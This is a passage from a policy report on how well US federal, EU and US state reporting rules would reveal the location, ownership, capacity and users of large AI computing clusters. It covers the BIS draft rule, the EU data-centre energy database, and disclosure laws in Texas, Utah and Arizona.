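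A foreign company with a cluster in the United States would usually have had to report, because such companies normally operate through an American subsidiary. Nebius, a Dutch company, owns a site in Vineland, New Jersey, that Microsoft probably uses. If the site has the 22,500 B300s that Globaia lists, it would exceed the 8-bit threshold by about 12 percent. The duty to report would be less certain if the Dutch parent owned the machines directly. Steptoe understood the draft to cover any entity located in the United States, but the draft's wording is "any person (individual)", which seems to mean only human beings.

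American developers can also rent clusters abroad from foreign owners. Epoch AI lists the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates as owned by G42, an Emirati company, and used by OpenAI. In June it expected the site to have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in operation by December 2026. G42 would have had no duty under the draft if it held the machines through an Emirati company. OpenAI would have had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations wherever it took place, but probably not the cluster.

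### Who acquires, develops or possesses a cluster

The duty covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, but neither the order nor the draft defined those verbs. They are easy to apply if one company does everything, but at the largest sites one company may put up the building, another buy the chips, a third run the site and a fourth use it.

Colossus 2 comes closest to the simple case. SpaceXAI develops AI models and owns the chips, so it would have been the obvious company to report. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, last updated in August 2026, lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI. For the first Colossus, which xAI built to train its own models, the June table lists Anthropic as the only user. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, describes Anthropic as a cloud customer paying SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month through 2029.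 A report that xAI filed when it built the first Colossus would have given the right owner, location and capacity, but an official who read it two years later would have been wrong about whose models ran there. The order's list of facts about clusters would not have required SpaceXAI to mention the change.

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, involves at least three companies. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns the computing hardware and OpenAI uses it. Oracle would have had to report because it acquired the machines and legally possesses them. Crusoe could argue that it developed a data center and not a computing cluster, although a cluster that needs its own power supply and cooling is hard to separate from its building. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the cluster, unless using a whole site under a long contract amounts to possession. A tenant possesses a rented house,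 but it is less clear whether a company possesses machines that it uses remotely in someone else's locked building.

If Crusoe and Oracle had both reported as a precaution, BIS would have received two entries for the same chips. It could have corrected this easily if both reports gave the address. The campus would have caused more confusion, because Epoch AI also lists a planned expansion at Abilene with Microsoft as both owner and user. A register that identified clusters only by town and land developer could have merged two unrelated projects.

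Amazon owns the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. Amazon would have had to report the cluster, and it would know both the capacity and the customer. But the order required three facts, and from them BIS would have learned only that Amazon had a very large cluster in Indiana.

Omitting the user matters more when several sites are added together. In June 2026 Epoch AI named Anthropic as the only user of three Amazon sites and of the first Colossus, which together had about 1.35 million H100-equivalents. Meta's four operating sites in the table had about 1.3 million. A register of owners would have shown all of Meta's capacity but none of Anthropic's. OpenAI would also have been missing, since Microsoft, Oracle, SoftBank and G42 own the sites it uses. Pilz and colleagues made the same point about their own dataset, noting that a cluster's location does not show who uses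 it because many clusters are available remotely. A list of owners is therefore a good guide to whether Google and Meta can train the largest models, but a very poor one for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has outside investors. According to TensorFeed, an aggregator whose figures should be treated with some caution, Meta announced it in 2024 as a $10 billion project of its own and restructured it in October 2025 as a $27 billion joint venture, owned 80 percent by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20 percent by Meta. Epoch AI still lists Meta as both owner and user, which makes sense because it defines the owner by the hardware. The reporting duty applied to computing clusters, not buildings, so Meta would have had to report the machines it installed, whoever held the shares in the property. If the investors had also bought the chips and leased them to Meta,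 both would have had to report, because the duty covered acquiring or possessing a cluster, and the investors would have acquired it while Meta possessed it.

Because BIS left "developing" undefined, Meta might not have reported its Hyperion campus until it planned to install the chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated the campus's operating capacity at zero and projected about 3.7 million H100-equivalents for January 2028.

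To remedy much of this, MIRI wanted BIS to add a fifth topic to the draft's list of questions, covering each cluster's location, capabilities, usage and security. It also wanted owners to identify large customers, describe planned expansions and name the recipients of any computing hardware they sold. With those answers, BIS could have tracked a change of user at Colossus and a transfer of chips between sites.

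### Why rules for cloud providers would miss a self-built cluster

The order's separate instruction on cloud providers might seem to account for the missing users. In January 2024, Commerce proposed the resulting rules for providers of "infrastructure as a service" (basic computing resources rented out over the internet), including a duty to verify foreign customers' identities. In its comment, CTA (2024), a trade association for consumer technology companies, objected that the definition of these services was too broad and asked Commerce to exclude, among other things, blockchain products and the networks that deliver web content. Those exclusions would not have affected large AI clusters.

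Any such rule applies only when somebody opens an account with a provider, so it does not cover a cluster that a company builds for itself. Even if Commerce had extended the rule to American customers, or lowered the amount of computing that triggers a report, it would have learned nothing about a site where Meta trains models on its own chips.

Once the owner rents out part of the site, the rule would apply to that part. SpaceXAI became a provider when it took Anthropic as a customer, but Commerce's proposal still would not have required a report, because Anthropic is an American company. A version that covered domestic customers would have revealed Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 but not SpaceXAI's own, so an authority that relied on it could have mistaken the rented part for the whole site.

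A reporting duty tied to the hardware does not require the owner to have customers. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a chip registry to track large concentrations of computing hardware. If such a registry recorded every large purchase and transfer, Meta's chips would appear in it whether Meta used them itself or rented them out. BIS could also add up the chips one company held in several buildings without first deciding whether a 290-gigabit-per-second link made them a single cluster.

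## The EU database of data-center energy use

BIS never finished its rule, so its draft shows what companies would have had to report but not how many would have complied. In the European Union, a reporting duty did take effect, and since 2024 data center operators have had to send figures to a central database. The duty is meant to save energy and water, and it covers bank servers and web hosts as well as AI clusters. Still, several of the required facts would be useful for overseeing AI, and the first round of reports shows how well such a duty works in practice.

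### Who must report, and when

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive of September 2023 requires the EU's 27 member states to pass laws that make the owners and operators of larger data centers publish certain facts about each site. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) also requires operators directly to send a longer list of figures to a European database. According to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), this second duty applies even where a government is late with its national law.

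Data centers must report if they have at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is enough for about 340 H100s. A cluster of B200s at the threshold of the 2023 US order would need 84 times as much power, so a frontier cluster could not fall below the EU's limit. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

The first reports were due on September 15, 2024, and covered 2023. Since then, the deadline has been May 15 each year, for the previous calendar year. A cluster that began operating on January 1, 2026 would not have to appear in the database until May 15, 2027. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, the record for a single site would grow fivefold in that time. Operators do not have to declare what they plan to build.

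Operators report through their member state's own platform if it has one, and otherwise directly to the European database. The Commission can see every entry, and each member state can see those from its own territory.

### What the declared figures would tell an overseer

Operators must give the data center's name, the names and contact details of its owner and operator, the municipality, the type of data center, and the month it opened. An overseer would learn from this that a site exists, roughly where it is, and whom to contact. The form has no field for a street address, but a 40-megawatt building is not hard to find within one municipality.

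Several buildings in one place can count as a single data center, but a campus with several data centers needs a separate report for each. An overseer could add up the entries with the same operator and municipality, but no field shows whether a fast network joins them into one cluster.

Installed IT power is the most useful figure because outsiders try to estimate the same quantity from cooling equipment, but two rules make it less precise. An operator that cannot determine the power of its installed equipment may report the maximum load the building can support, if it says which figure it used. If the power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A site that had 100 megawatts installed until the end of June and 300 afterward would report 200, a third less than it had in December. Averaging matters much more for a frontier cluster under construction than for an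 ordinary data center.

Operators also report the total energy a site used and the part that went to computing equipment. They must meter every supply that enters the site, including backup generators, so the total should include behind-the-meter power, which a utility's records would miss. Comparing the energy figures with installed power shows how heavily the equipment was used. For example, a 100-megawatt cluster whose equipment used 700 gigawatt-hours in a year ran at 80 percent of capacity on average.

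Power per square meter of computer room gives a clue about the type of equipment, because racks of accelerators draw far more power than ordinary servers in the same space. The average German entry has 2,931 kilowatts on 2,652 square meters, or 1.1 kilowatts per square meter. A figure many times higher would be a good reason to ask what was in the hall.

Operators also declare how much data enters and leaves the site. This traffic is a poor measure of how much computing takes place inside, although a sharp rise might suggest that a developer had spread one training run over several campuses. Most of the other fields cover water, refrigerants, waste heat and renewable energy. They would help an overseer only indirectly, for instance in checking whether the declared cooling fits the declared power.

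### No field for chips or customers

None of the fields identifies accelerators. The closest is "ICT capacity for servers", for which operators add up their servers' scores on SERT, a standard test of server performance and efficiency. They can use the manufacturer's score or estimate one, for example from a table of central processor part numbers. In an AI server, however, accelerators do most of the computing. The consultants who analyzed the first reports for the Commission wrote that the measure may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU-based servers. According to EUDCA, operators must report it only for equipment installed after June 6, 2024.

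So an overseer would have to estimate AI capacity from power alone, which is a rough guide even among AI clusters. It is rougher in this database, because a data center that declares 100 megawatts could be full of web servers with almost no capacity for AI.

The database also has no field for the customer's name. More than half of the data centers in the first round were colocation centers, where the operator provides space, power and cooling and customers bring their own machines. The European Commission allows these operators to collect data from their customers through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism". If an AI developer installed 50,000 accelerators in a rented hall, the database would include the operator's name but not the developer's.

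The database would reveal more about a cluster that a developer built for itself. The regulation defines an "enterprise data centre" as one that a company operates solely for its own computing needs. If the entry listed a developer as the operator of a data center of that type, an overseer would know both who ran the site and who used it. If the developer later rented out servers, the site would no longer fit the definition, and the developer would presumably have to change the entry to "co-hosting". If the first Colossus had been in the EU, the database might have shown that xAI was no longer its only user, but not that Anthropic had started using it.

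### How many data centers reported

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY and two research institutes prepared, covers the first round of reporting. By June 20, 2025, nine months after the deadline, 770 data centers had reported figures. The consultants estimated that the EU had 2,199, which gives a response rate of 35 percent.

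| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| 20 other countries | 718 | 127 | 18% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Without Germany, the rate drops to 25 percent. The analysis contains no figures at all from Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia. (Estonia sent ranges for three sites, which the consultants couldn't use.)

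The 35 percent is uncertain because nobody knows how many data centers had to report. No member state could supply a full count of the data centers on its territory, so the Commission had to use outside lists to find out how many reports were missing, even though it had the legal power to demand them. The consultants relied largely on Data Center Map, a commercial directory in which operators list themselves voluntarily, and on estimates from trade associations. The resulting total includes sites below 500 kilowatts, which mostly had no duty to report. The 770 reports also include such sites, and only 608 were clearly above the limit. For Germany, the assessment gives both 456 data centers and, from another directory, 529. Fabbri (2026), in *Data centres*, put the EU total at almost 2,800 in August 2026.

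Energy use gives another measure of completeness. The country totals in the assessment add up to about 14 terawatt-hours for 2023. The European Commission (2025) put the consumption of all EU data centers at 70 terawatt-hours in 2024. Even allowing for a year's growth, the reports covered only about a fifth of the energy. If the missing sites had mostly been small, the reports would have covered a larger share of the energy than of the sites, so many large data centers were probably missing.

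Some of the absences have innocent explanations. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Colocation operators often did not have their customers' figures. At a workshop in March 2025, 75 percent of the 71 people who rated the reporting system found it difficult or fairly difficult. The Commission also had trouble reminding operators because it had no list of them and had to ask trade associations to pass messages on.

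These problems would be much smaller in a system for frontier clusters, because a few dozen sites with a handful of owners are easier to track than 2,000 data centers, and a company like Microsoft or Google can fill in a difficult form. But the Irish figure shows that a reporting duty depends on the authority that collects the reports. If several authorities collect them, the register will be incomplete until the slowest one has done its part.

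Germany has by far the best reporting record among the larger countries, with usable figures for installed power in 98.5 percent of its entries and for total energy in 99.1 percent. In the Netherlands, 31 of the 85 data centers did not report installed power, the figure that matters most for overseeing AI. Germany's national Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 requires reports from data centers above 300 kilowatts and sets efficiency targets. This law probably explains part of Germany's lead, though the assessment did not test this.

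The rules have become stricter since the first round. In 2024, operators could leave out energy and water figures that they could not measure for technical reasons, if they explained why. That option ended with the reports due in May 2025. Colocation operators could still give partial figures for server and storage capacity in 2025, but not in 2026. Later rounds should therefore have fewer blank fields, but the stricter rules do not help find operators who fail to report.

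### How far the figures can be trusted

Across the EU, 93.9 percent of entries contained a usable figure for installed power, and 96.9 percent contained one for total energy. The consultants also tested whether the figures were plausible, and these tests varied a great deal in strictness.

One test required the installed power in kilowatts to be no larger than the energy used in kilowatt-hours. This is a weak test, because an entry fails only if the energy it declares would run the equipment at full power for less than one hour in the year. About 97 percent of the entries passed, and about 20 data centers failed.

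A stricter test checked whether each data center's declared energy was consistent with its declared power. It divided the energy by the power to get the equivalent number of hours at full load. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result is impossible. Of the entries tested, 68.7 percent passed and 183 fell outside the expected range, typically below 50 hours or above 8,760.

The consultants judged 76.8 percent of the data centers reliable, which they rounded to "around 80%" in their conclusion. Both figures look too high, because the consultants counted only 151 potentially unreliable data centers overall, fewer than the 183 that failed the full-load test alone.

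The installed-power figures contain some very large errors. The EU average in the assessment is 17,075 kilowatts, but the median is 1,287. At that average, the roughly 720 data centers that gave a figure would total more than 12 gigawatts, while the country totals in the same document add up to 3.7 gigawatts. The consultants attribute such discrepancies to outliers or possible confusion about units. An operator who enters watts in a field meant for kilowatts overstates its site's power a thousandfold, and one such entry can distort the average for the whole EU.

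Some country totals also look doubtful. French data centers reported 1,311 megawatts of installed power and 2,417 gigawatt-hours of energy use, which would mean they ran at 21 percent of capacity on average. The same calculation gives 56 percent for German data centers. Either some of the French power figures are too high or a lot of energy use is missing from the French reports.

All of these tests compare an operator's figures with one another, so an operator that halved its reported power, energy, water and floor area would have passed every one. Someone would have had to look at the actual building to catch this. The consultants could not, because the European Commission gave them the data without names and with no location more precise than the country. The reporting software had no automatic checks at the time. The Commission was planning to add warnings for implausible figures, which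 should catch confused units and typing mistakes but not carefully falsified figures.

### Why the site data are secret

To make data centers more transparent, Article 12 of the directive requires operators to publish each site's name, owner, municipality, installed power and energy performance, except for information that the law protects as a trade secret. But Article 5(5) of the delegated regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep confidential everything in the database about individual data centers.

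In the regulation's introduction, the European Commission gives two reasons why it must keep all the site-level figures confidential: operators need not publish trade secrets, and the directive says that the public should have access to the database "on an aggregated level". The first reason does not justify withholding every figure, because a trade-secret exception protects only facts that are secret, and the year in which a data center opened rarely is. The second is a better argument, because the directive does not guarantee public access to individual entries.

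Article 5(5) also affects people who request the data under EU laws on access to documents and environmental information. Those laws protect commercial interests, but they normally require an authority to weigh the harm from a disclosure against the public interest in it. Article 5(5) classifies all figures about individual sites in advance as commercially sensitive. A critic can reasonably object that a delegated regulation may fill in a directive's details but not reverse its purpose. A defender can answer that Article 5(5) binds only authorities, so operators still have to publish their own figures under national law. In practice, the public must then search for hundreds of separate publications. One suggestion for improving the national platforms was to add a field showing where each operator's data are publicly available.

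The practical argument for secrecy is that operators might report less, or less honestly, if competitors could read the results, because electricity use reveals something about a company's costs and how much business it has. But the first round was fully secret and most data centers still seem not to have reported, so confidentiality was not enough to make operators comply. Publishing the results might have made reporting worse.

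The argument is also much stronger for annual energy use, which may well be sensitive, than for the names and municipalities of the data centers that reported. Competitors would learn very little from a list of those, but a local journalist could use it to notice that a large data center nearby was missing. Because Article 5(5) keeps the names confidential too, outsiders cannot check whether the register is complete. The US Defense Production Act would have caused the same problem with BIS's reports.

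Despite the secrecy, some published totals reveal the figures of individual sites. The Commission must publish totals for each country, and the minimum of three data centers per published figure applies only to averages broken down by type or size. Only one data center reported in each of Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta, so each country's total is that site's own figure. Malta's data center declared 0.64 megawatts of installed power and 7.95 gigawatt-hours of energy, and the assessment gives its ratio of total energy to computing energy as 1.40. Its computing equipment would therefore have used about 5.7 gigawatt-hours, but 0.64 megawatts running continuously for a year comes to only 5.6. Readers can thus tell from the public figures that at least one of the three must be slightly wrong.

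### How much frontier computing the EU has

The published totals also give a little information about very large sites. Sixteen Belgian data centers reported, with 236 megawatts between them. Only one was in the top size class, above 10 megawatts. Even if the 14 others that gave their size had all been at the upper limit of their classes, they would have had 61 megawatts together. So the remaining one must have declared at least 175. Filled with H100s, a site of that size would be more than twice as large as the threshold in the 2023 US order. (Three of the Belgian entries failed the one-hour test, so the figure may be wrong.)

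By the same calculation, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden each had at least one data center above 42 megawatts, enough for a cluster of B200s at the threshold. This doesn't show whether any of the five sites contained accelerators. The top size class also has no upper limit, so it groups an 11-megawatt office facility with a gigawatt campus.

The EU probably has only a small share of the world's frontier computing. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset from March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and China had 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for the EU and everyone else. Electricity figures also suggest a small share. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the capacity of all EU data centers in 2025 as 12 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimates for two American sites, New Carlisle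 and Colossus 2, total almost 2 gigawatts of IT power, nearly all of it for AI.

A reasonable guess for the EU's share is therefore a few percent. Even a complete and accurate European database would miss most of the clusters that frontier developers build for themselves. This could change, since EU data-center capacity is expected to reach 28 gigawatts by 2030.

### The 2026 rating scheme

In September 2026 the European Commission published a further regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which uses the reported figures to rate each site. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had two months to examine it before it could enter into force. The database is to create the first labels by August 15, 2027, and new ones every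 year after that.

A label will show how efficiently a data center uses energy and water, with a code that links to a public entry. InfoCom reports that other site-level data remain confidential under a weaker form of the confidentiality clause, and that the scheme does not provide for publishing a site's total electricity use. The public will therefore not learn how large a data center is.

The list of labels may be the most valuable part for an AI overseer. Only data centers that have submitted their figures will get a label, so outsiders should then be able to see which sites have reported and look for those that haven't. The efficiency rating would also help a little. Outsiders who know a site's total power from a permit could estimate its IT power using the site's published ratio of total to computing energy, instead of assuming Epoch AI's typical factor of 1.3.

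Operators will also be able to submit planned figures for data centers that have not yet opened. This is voluntary, so an overseer could not rely on it for advance notice of a new cluster.

The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards, which it expects to adopt in the second quarter of 2027. If a site has to meet a limit, its operator has more reason to distort the figures. The easiest way to make a data center look efficient is to overstate the share of energy that goes to computing. That would make a cluster look larger than it is, which would worry anyone overseeing AI less than making it look smaller.

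## US state disclosure laws for large electricity users

The United States has no federal database like the EU's, but states regulate electric utilities, and several now require information about large loads, meaning electricity customers above a certain size, often 20 to 100 megawatts. Lawmakers mostly want to keep households from paying for power lines that data centers need, or to protect scarce water. Some of the filings could also show where a frontier cluster is being built and how much power it will have, although lawmakers did not have oversight of AI developers in mind.

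Texas requires disclosures when a company asks for a grid connection, Utah requires yearly reports from operators of new data centers, and Arizona requires utilities to report on their largest new customers.

| | Texas SB 6 (2025) | Utah HB 76 (2026) | Arizona HB 2756 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Company that wants a grid connection | Data center operator | Electric utility |
| Who receives it | The utility, then the grid operator and the state commission | State Division of Water Rights | State commission, or a public utility's own governing body |
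| What | Duplicate requests, control of the land, financial security, backup generators | Location, expected and actual water withdrawals | Number of connection requests and completed connections |
| When | With the request; backup generators once connected | Before construction, then by July 1 each year | Every six months |
| Who may read it | The recipients only | Anyone, for each site's withdrawals | The act does not specify |

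### Connection requests in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in 2025, covers anyone who requests a new or expanded connection to that grid if the total load at the site would exceed 75 megawatts. The state's Public Utility Commission may lower this threshold but not raise it.

At Epoch AI's typical ratio of facility power to IT power, a 75-megawatt facility has about 58 megawatts for computing, enough for about 27,500 B200s. The 2023 federal order would have covered a cluster of 20,000, so a developer could build a cluster in Texas slightly above the old federal threshold without disclosing anything under SB 6. The largest self-built clusters use many times more than 75 megawatts.

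An applicant must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar request" elsewhere in Texas whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw its request to that utility. The utility may share the answer only with the commission and ERCOT. The applicant may also withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details, which weakens the rule considerably. If a developer applied to four utilities for a single 500-megawatt campus, ERCOT could receive four disclosures without enough detail to tell that they concern the same campus. The rule doesn't cover requests in other states, so a company choosing between Texas and Oklahoma doesn't have to disclose its Oklahoma request.

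Once connected, a customer must describe its backup generators to the utility, which passes the information to ERCOT. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can then have large customers switch to their own power or cut their use. The act counts generators as backup only if they cannot export to the grid and together can serve at least half of the site's demand. A 400-megawatt campus with 190 megawatts of diesel generators would therefore not have to report them, because they cover less than half its demand. When a site does have to report, its demand can be at most twice the backup it declares, so a campus that declares 250 megawatts cannot have a demand above 500.

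Applicants must also show that they own, lease or otherwise control the land, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, and commit money toward the transmission lines they need. The applicant may be a property developer or a company created for one project, so the application doesn't have to name the AI developer behind it. Local officials sometimes don't know who the developer is either. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) reports that someone asked Hood County commissioners to support a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without telling them whose project it was.

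ERCOT may see any information that utilities collect under these standards, but the act exempts customer-specific and competitively sensitive information from the state's public-records law.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) wrote separate rules to implement the act. Its slides from October 2025 describe a forecasting rule intended to keep "phantom" load out of ERCOT's projections. A letter from a utility's officer would no longer be enough on its own to get a project into the forecast. The project would also need financial commitments, proof of site control and disclosure of duplicate requests.

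The main rule, on connection standards, took longer. The commission published a draft in March 2026, and Boldt (2026) expected it to impose substantial financial and disclosure obligations, in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that on September 18 the commission adopted a softer version, which dropped a non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to reach their milestones. Those changes concern money and deadlines, and the commission could not have dropped the disclosures that the act itself requires.

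The draft also conflicted in practice with tax incentives. Companies that apply for state or local incentives usually have to show that they would not build without them. The National Law Review warns that early proof of site control and financial commitment makes this claim harder to defend. A company can therefore benefit from looking undecided for as long as possible, which gives it a reason to keep several requests open and disclose little about any of them.

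### Why the queue overstates what companies will build

The highest demand ever recorded on the ERCOT grid is a little over 90 gigawatts. At the end of 2024, ERCOT had requests from large new customers for 63 gigawatts of connections. By June 18, 2026, it was tracking more than 438 gigawatts, nearly 89 percent of it for data centers, according to the Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). In August, Walton (2026) reported the latest figure, 474 gigawatts, in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*.

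If all the data centers in that queue were built, they would need enough power for almost 350 sites the size of Colossus 2. The officials in charge of the queue do not expect that much demand. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". ERCOT's chief executive had said in April that he expected less growth than the forecast showed.

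McEntush, who writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, blames developers for submitting the same project at several sites and, in many cases, planning buildings for which they have no customer. Connections are scarce, so an early place in the queue can be valuable even to a company that has never run a data center. Developers therefore have reason to file many requests when each one costs little.

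In June 2026 the commission approved a procedure called Batch Zero that makes speculation more expensive. ERCOT will study all qualifying projects of 75 megawatts or more together and divide the available grid capacity among them. To compete for a share, a project needed proof of site control, financial security and a notarized attestation by July 24, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). ERCOT planned to announce by April 2027 how many megawatts each project could draw in each of six years, but the governor's intervention in August delayed the process.

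That six-year schedule would be more useful to an overseer than the total in the queue. A satellite image can show a building under construction but not how fast the owner intends to fill it. However, the schedule would describe only permission to draw power, and a developer might install its machines later than planned or never.

An inflated queue does less harm to AI oversight than to grid planning. A planner who believes the total might order power lines that nobody needs. An overseer looking for frontier clusters mainly needs the real ones to be on the list. False entries waste time, but a few hundred projects are few enough to investigate individually.

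### What the governor's audit obtained

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in ERCOT's queue. Projects that failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). In September, he told the state's environmental agency to withhold permits until the audit was finished. ERCOT set out to survey more than 400 data centers, Weber (2026) reported that month in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*.

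The survey had more than 250 questions, and 95 percent of the projects had responded by December 3, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). McEntush writes that only 28 of 377 companies, or 7 percent, had answered an earlier state survey of resource use by June.

The gap is too large to come only from one figure counting projects and the other counting companies. The penalty is the most likely explanation. A company that has spent billions on a campus can ignore a small fine, but losing its grid connection or permit might stop the project. This is probably the best evidence from any American state that companies will answer a long and intrusive questionnaire if the authority controls something they need. The higher figure also compares well with the 35 percent of data centers that reported in the EU's first round.

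The 95 percent figure is a limited measure of completeness because ERCOT took its list from its own queue, which leaves out sites that never asked for a connection. Responses can also be incomplete or false. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present its findings to the commission a week later, so outsiders could not yet judge the quality of the answers. The topics that KEDT and Patel list do not include accelerators or computing capacity.

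ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential and to publish only totals. It later asked the companies for permission to publish each project's energy use, water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. Six projects, at most 1.5 percent of those asked, indicated they were willing. ERCOT's senior vice president, Chad Seely, thought worries about exact locations might partly explain the low number, so ERCOT decided to ask for permission to publish the county instead. It would not let companies choose which of the other facts to release.

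ERCOT will not publish a list of the projects that refuse publication. A resident who knows of a large building site therefore can't tell whether its owner refused, did not respond, or was never in the queue. The secrecy of the EU database causes the same problem.

Texas's current arrangements may not last. Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor on January 19, 2027, has promised a moratorium on data centers. Some legislators have proposed making all agreements between data centers and municipalities public, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. These agreements might reveal more about a site's owner than disclosures under SB 6 do.

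### Yearly reports from operators in Utah

The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (HB 76, 2026) took effect in May 2026. They cover data centers that begin operating on or after July 1, 2026, have at least 10,000 square feet of buildings and withdraw at least 75 acre-feet (about 92 million liters) of water a year.

An operator must file its first report between 90 and 360 days before construction begins. The report names the municipality and county and estimates how much water the site will withdraw each year. Once the site opens, the operator reports the previous calendar year's actual withdrawals by July 1. The state must publish each site's withdrawal figures by September 1, "not in the aggregate".

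This disclosure is far more useful to outsiders than anything in SB 6. The act lets an operator ask the state to keep its plans for treating and reusing water confidential, but not the location or the amount withdrawn. However, the state may wait until September 2028 to publish an estimate it receives in January 2027, and by then the data center might be almost finished.

Water use is a poor measure of computing capacity because it depends on how the operator cools the machines. A modest site with evaporative cooling can use more water than a huge one that recirculates it in a closed loop. But the threshold is low enough to catch most large clusters. A site that ran 42 megawatts of computing equipment all year, enough for 20,000 B200s, would reach it by using a quarter of a liter of water per kilowatt-hour, and a site with a gigawatt of equipment would reach it at a hundredth of a liter.

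The act's definition may not cover some AI clusters. It applies to facilities whose "primary service" is to disseminate, manage and store data, so an owner who used a cluster only to train its own models could argue that the cluster provides computing rather than storage. A court might well reject this argument, but a lawmaker who wanted to include AI clusters would have worded the definition differently.

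Utah's HB 76 carries a small penalty. After notifying an operator that its report is missing or incomplete, the state can fine it up to $100 a day, or $36,500 for a full year. The act's terms reflect a compromise with operators, according to The Water Report's *New Law Mandates Utah Data Center Water Reporting*. HB 76 does not require operators to report electricity use. A separate Utah bill would have them report it to their utility, which would pass on only combined figures, according to an unreviewed summary from Better Utah.

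### Reports from utilities in Arizona

Utilities are a good source of information because they know their customers' electricity demand and have less reason than the customers to hide it. A utility's report could serve as a check on what a developer declares about its own cluster. Arizona's law provides little of this advantage.

Arizona's *House Bill 2756* (2026), which the governor approved on June 4, requires reports every six months on new "extra high load factor customers". A customer's load factor is its average demand divided by its peak demand, and data centers have a high one because they run day and night. The act leaves the exact definition of these customers to the state's Corporation Commission and, for the largest public utility, to that utility's governing body.

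Each report must state how many such customers asked for a connection in the past six months and how many connections the utility completed. The utility need not name the customers or give their locations or megawatts, and a gigawatt campus counts the same as any smaller customer that meets the definition. A developer that applies to two utilities counts twice in the state's total.

The Arizona House's version of the bill would have required quarterly reports and made public utilities that conduct system planning include large electricity users in their growth projections. The final act omitted both requirements. It exempts member-owned cooperatives and companies with 40,000 connections or fewer, and the reporting duty expires at the end of 2033.

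Other states have found ways to learn more from suppliers. Under an Idaho law of April 2026, a utility can serve a new large load only under a contract that the state commission has approved, so the commission sees each customer individually. Virginia will require water suppliers to report how much they deliver each month to data centers that hold state air permits. If a supplier serves only one such data center, its total will reveal that site's water consumption. *State-level data center acts 2026* (Debtwire Municipals, 2026) lists both laws among the acts that governors had signed by June 14.

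The same list describes an Oklahoma law that could give the earliest warning. It requires a new customer of 75 megawatts or more to notify its neighbors, the county and the state commission within 60 days of acquiring land, when satellite images may not yet show any construction.

### Broader proposals and the objection from competition

By March 2026, legislators in 15 states had introduced bills that touch on the reporting of data centers' water use, according to Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026). Some of the bills covered much more than water use.

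California's AB 1577, as introduced in January, would have given an AI overseer more information than any of the enacted laws. Owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity would have had to report monthly to the state's Energy Commission. The reports would have covered every street address, the owner and operator, the total and installed IT capacity, the energy used and the electricity generated on site. Owners would also have had to give the local authority estimates when applying for a permit. The list of reported items closely resembles the EU's, and neither includes accelerators or the operator's customers. The California figures would have been weeks old, compared with up to 17 months old for the EU's.

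Under California's AB 1577, the public would see only anonymized totals. Debtwire Municipals' list ends in June, when the legislature was still in session, so it is unclear whether the bill later became law.

Colorado's SB 26-102 would have required new data centers with a peak load above 30 megawatts to report their electricity and water use every year, starting in June 2028. The state would have published the compiled information. The 30-megawatt threshold applied to the whole facility, so the bill would have covered every cluster large enough for the 2023 federal order. It would also have required data centers to match all their electricity use with renewable power from 2031, which would have cost far more than reporting. Debtwire Municipals lists no Colorado act and does not list Maryland's HB 1411, so both reporting proposals seem to have failed in 2026. Maryland's governor did sign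 a different energy law, HB 1532, in May.

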